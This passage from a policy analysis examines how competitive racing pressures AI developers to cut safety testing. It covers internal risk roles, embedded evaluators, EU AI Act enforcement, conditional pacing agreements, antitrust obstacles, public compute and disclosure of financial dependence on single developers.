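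- *Oversight* belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- *Ownership* belongs to the executives who run research or products, since their work creates the risk.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to at least one executive who doesn't run research or products.
- *Assurance* belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements work.

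Small companies can use simpler arrangements for every role except ownership. At Tarn, the third role would have gone to an executive with no launch of their own to protect. However, none of the roles gives its holder the power to stop a launch alone. A developer that judges a model's risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess it again, but whether that happens depends largely on who makes the judgement.

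Even when the power to stop launches is well designed, many of the stops will look like mistakes. Suppose a developer plans ten launches a year, and one of the models has a serious flaw. A reviewer who stops 80% of flawed launches and 10% of sound ones will stop an average of 0.8 flawed launches and 0.9 sound ones a year, so more than half of the delays will be unnecessary. Managers who remember those delays may press the reviewer to be more lenient. The company has to accept the delays in advance, which is harder when a rival is about to launch.

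**Whistleblower protection.** An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a test ended early. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous staff surveys, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The European Commission has opened an online tool for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

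Legal protection for whistleblowers costs little, but it works only if someone recognises the danger and is willing to report it. An employee whose savings are mostly company shares may hesitate even when the company can't legally punish them.

In October 2026 the Commission published guidance on these duties, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on the four roles, because they most needed clarifying, and covers resources and risk culture in less depth. Resources may matter more for a developer in a race, since a risk officer without enough chips cannot complete the tests.

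**Embedded evaluators.** In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to their systems and staff, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety procedures and report incidents as they happened. Amodei modelled the idea on supervisors who work inside large banks, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI (2026).

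An embedded evaluator could see Tarn shorten its tests on the day it happened, whereas an auditor who arrives later sees only the results. But the company might still not fix the problem. US bank supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't made the bank fix those weaknesses quickly enough. AI evaluators would have less power than those supervisors, and a company that chooses and pays its evaluators can also replace them. To be much use against a determined manager, evaluators would need a guaranteed term and a right to report to a regulator or the public.

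### What the EU has enforced so far

Developers that sign the Code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework. They must review at least once a year whether they have followed it, record any failures and the reasons, and explain every change to the framework. They must also give the Office a detailed report on each model by the day it goes on sale. The Office can let a developer submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so it may not see the full report in time to prevent a rushed launch. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

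After a serious incident, the developer must investigate the causes and report the chain of events that led to it. An investigator could use this duty to find out who shortened a test and why. But the Code describes the analysis mainly in terms of the model's outputs and failed safeguards, so a company could complete the analysis without mentioning a deadline.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.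 Some of the questions were about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents: how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. In an open letter that the newsletter also summarises, three civil society groups urged the EU to go beyond questions if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to verify claims about compute use and test results.

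None of these reported questions is about whether a rival's launch shortened the tests. The requests show that the Office is willing to use its powers against leading developers, but four months of questions can't show whether enforcement changes their decisions.

Fines alone might not stop developers from rushing to launch. Under the AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $2 billion could be fined up to $60 million. If a three-month delay would cost it a tenth of its sales, or $200 million, it would be cheaper to launch and pay the fine. The Office's power to order a model off the market is a stronger threat, because the developer would lose the sales it was rushing to win.

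### Promises between rivals

A developer may be willing to test for longer if its rivals do the same. Anthropic's current policy contains promises that take effect only when competitors can show strong safety measures. They could help where developers race mainly because they don't trust one another, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The weakness of conditional promises is that the least careful company can release all the others from theirs. Suppose three developers each promise to test for twelve weeks as long as all their close rivals do. If a newcomer launches after five weeks, all three can drop their promises. They could make the promises more robust by agreeing to keep them as long as developers with, say, 80% of the industry's compute comply. Someone would then have to measure that share, and the three would have to tolerate a small rival that moves faster.

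In Amodei's second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on a pace of development. They would set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software on its own, for example, would have to pass certain safety tests before further development. They might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. His third step would bring in other governments and require international inspections.

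An agreed pace of development would address the race directly. In Gan's model, even a modest common rule, one that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. These figures depend on the same debatable assumptions as Gan's other results. The delay would also postpone any benefits from the models, such as new medicines, a loss that Gan doesn't count.

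Such a rule needs checks, because a developer that secretly breaks it gains an advantage over those that comply. Suppose inspectors examine a developer's computer records in randomly chosen weeks and always recognise a forbidden training run. If each week has a 10% chance of inspection, an eight-week run escapes detection 43% of the time. If the chance is 25%, an eight-week run escapes only 10% of the time, but a two-week run still escapes 56% of the time. Inspectors would also need records from cloud companies, since a developer could rent chips for the run.

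Gan's model suggests an alternative in which every developer publishes its findings on how to make models more capable as soon as it has them. Nobody could then get ahead, and all developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers could publish late or keep their best ideas secret. Publishing would also be risky because foreign rivals and people who want to misuse AI would read the findings.

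The White House accord of September 2026 requires little compared with these proposals. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. It might still make safety spending a little easier, because several rivals promised to bear the same costs. But the companies don't have to publish the audits, so none can easily tell whether the others have kept their promises.

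State laws can bind rivals that would never sign an agreement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a state also required every large developer to hire an auditor, none could save money by skipping the audit. But each would still gain by launching first, so the law would not have much effect on the race unless it made developers delay a launch after a bad audit.

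### When cooperation becomes collusion

Competition law is a serious obstacle to AI developers agreeing on how fast to proceed. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effect. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

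Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a promise to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If restricting output were the promise's only purpose, the companies' safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, while each company chose its own launch dates, would be much easier to defend.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who argued that competition makes models unsafe would face much the same difficulty.

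Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view alongside a warning from Europe, where the European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion. They had worked together on cleaner exhausts but agreed not to do better than the law required. A pact between AI developers to test for exactly twelve weeks would look more like the carmakers' agreement than a pact to test for at least twelve weeks, which would leave developers free to compete by testing for longer.

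US officials have encouraged narrow cooperation on safety but resisted a special antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

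Woodward also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Google about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards. But the statement doesn't settle whether the two companies could agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

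Companies also lack general guidance on cooperating with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them when *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical newsletter article, appeared in 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, which is slower than following published guidance but safer than guessing what the law allows.

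Developers disagree about how much permission they need to cooperate. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

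Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They cite as evidence the executives' public support for Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Praising an essay isn't obviously an agreement, and the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. But the threat of such lawsuits gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown at all.

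Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. A $20 million safety audit would be 1% of annual sales for a developer that sells $2 billion a year, and 20% for one that sells $100 million. If the large developers decide what the audit requires, they can make it expensive enough to keep small rivals out.

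Governments can avoid much of this trouble by setting the rule themselves. Developers would then obey a law instead of making a private deal, and officials could set lighter duties for companies whose models pose little danger. But governments may act slowly, and developers would still lobby over the rule's content.

### Wider access to compute and data

Public computing facilities let people use advanced chips without a long contract or the help of a large developer. The EU offers start-ups and researchers time on its public supercomputers, and California's 2025 law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

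The effect on safety depends on who gets the chips. A government could rent 1,000 chips for independent evaluators, as many as Tarn originally set aside for its own tests. Running them all year would cost about $26 million, assuming a rent of $3 per chip per hour. During a shortage, however, the government would be renting chips that others wanted, which would raise prices slightly for everyone else.

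If the government gave the chips to another developer instead, it might give customers an alternative supplier but also add a close competitor to the race. In the Armstrong model, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. The effect should be smaller if the new developers are far behind, because they have little chance of winning and put less pressure on the leaders. But such developers are also poor replacements if a leading model fails. Governments can reduce this conflict by giving evaluators priority for public chips and requiring developers that use the chips to publish their safety tests.

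Public compute wouldn't end dependence on large suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) noted that Amazon rented computing power to developers such as Anthropic while selling competing models. It also described a deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest €15 million in the French developer Mistral and give it access to Microsoft's supercomputers and customers. The UK's competition authority decided in May 2024 that this partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Merger rules can therefore miss a deal that gives a developer much of its computing power but gives the supplier little formal control.

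Authorities could forbid clauses in such deals that stop a supplier from serving a developer's rivals, and require several months' notice before a supplier cuts off a customer. Six months' notice would have given the bank in the earlier example time to test a replacement model, though the rule would need an exception for customers who use AI to commit crimes. Authorities should be more careful about limiting the length of contracts, because chip and memory makers rely on long ones to pay for new factories. A supplier can sign a ten-year contract with one developer and still sell the rest of its capacity to others.

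Shared data would reduce another advantage of the largest companies. Libraries could release books that are out of copyright, and owners of newer work could offer every developer a licence at the same price. A lawful and affordable archive would give developers less reason to use pirated copies. But it would also help more developers enter the competition, and models trained on the same archive might make the same mistakes.

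Some participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues proposed the opposite: much stricter data protection, which would leave developers with less to train on. That might slow the race, but it would favour companies that already hold large data collections. The evidence doesn't show which policy would be safer, partly because outsiders know little about which data each developer uses for training. The AI Office's questions about missing data summaries may help with that.

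### Limiting the damage when a developer fails

Better disclosure could reveal how much depends on one AI developer before that developer gets into trouble. Suppose three banks each lend to a different data-centre firm and believe their risks are separate. If all three firms rent mainly to the same developer, Tarn, its failure would hit all three banks at once. The banks would find this out in time only if the firms had to disclose how much of their income came from each large tenant, and Tarn had to disclose how much it had promised to pay.

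Nvidia already publishes its guarantees, and central banks publish estimates for the sector, but a privately held developer can keep most of its contracts confidential. Disclosure would make loans more expensive for developers that have promised too much, which is partly its purpose. It could also frighten many lenders into withdrawing at once. Regulators could reduce that danger by requiring regular reports from the start, so that lenders learn of problems gradually.

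A developer could also write a plan for its own bankruptcy, as regulators require large banks to do. The plan would set out who keeps the models running, who guards the files that hold their parameters, and how customers move to another supplier.

Such a plan needs money that lenders can't take. Suppose Tarn pays $4 billion a year for compute and uses a fifth of it to serve customers. Keeping the service running for six months would cost $400 million, a fifth of Tarn's annual sales of $2 billion. If Tarn borrowed the money at 10% and held it in a separate account earning 4%, the reserve would cost $24 million a year. That is cheap compared with leaving 4,000 companies without a model overnight. But nobody has tried this with a leading AI developer, and a company short of cash would be tempted to put it off.

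### What an assessor could track

An assessor can't observe competitive pressure directly, but can track the decisions it is likely to affect, such as how many days a developer spends on testing. To separate competition from other causes, the assessor should compare each figure with rivals' launch dates and with the same figure at developers that face less competition. Some figures are easy to manipulate. If testing days become a target, for example, a company could stretch a small test over more weeks, so the assessor should also count how many deliberately planted flaws the testers find.

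| Indicator | Warning sign | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing days per release | A fall just before a rival's launch | Rarely |
| Safety's share of compute | A fall when customer demand rises | Partly: Anthropic has published figures for one week |
| Launches delayed for safety, and who decided | Warnings increase but delays don't | Only when a company announces them |
| Changes to safety policies | Weaker rules soon after a rival's move | Mostly: OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs |
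| Share of a developer's income owed to one supplier | Payments grow faster than sales | Partly: some large contracts are known |
| Share of a data-centre firm's income from one developer | More than the firm could lose and still pay its debts | Sometimes, if the firm has publicly traded shares or bonds |
| Notice a supplier must give before ending service | Less time than customers need to switch | Rarely |
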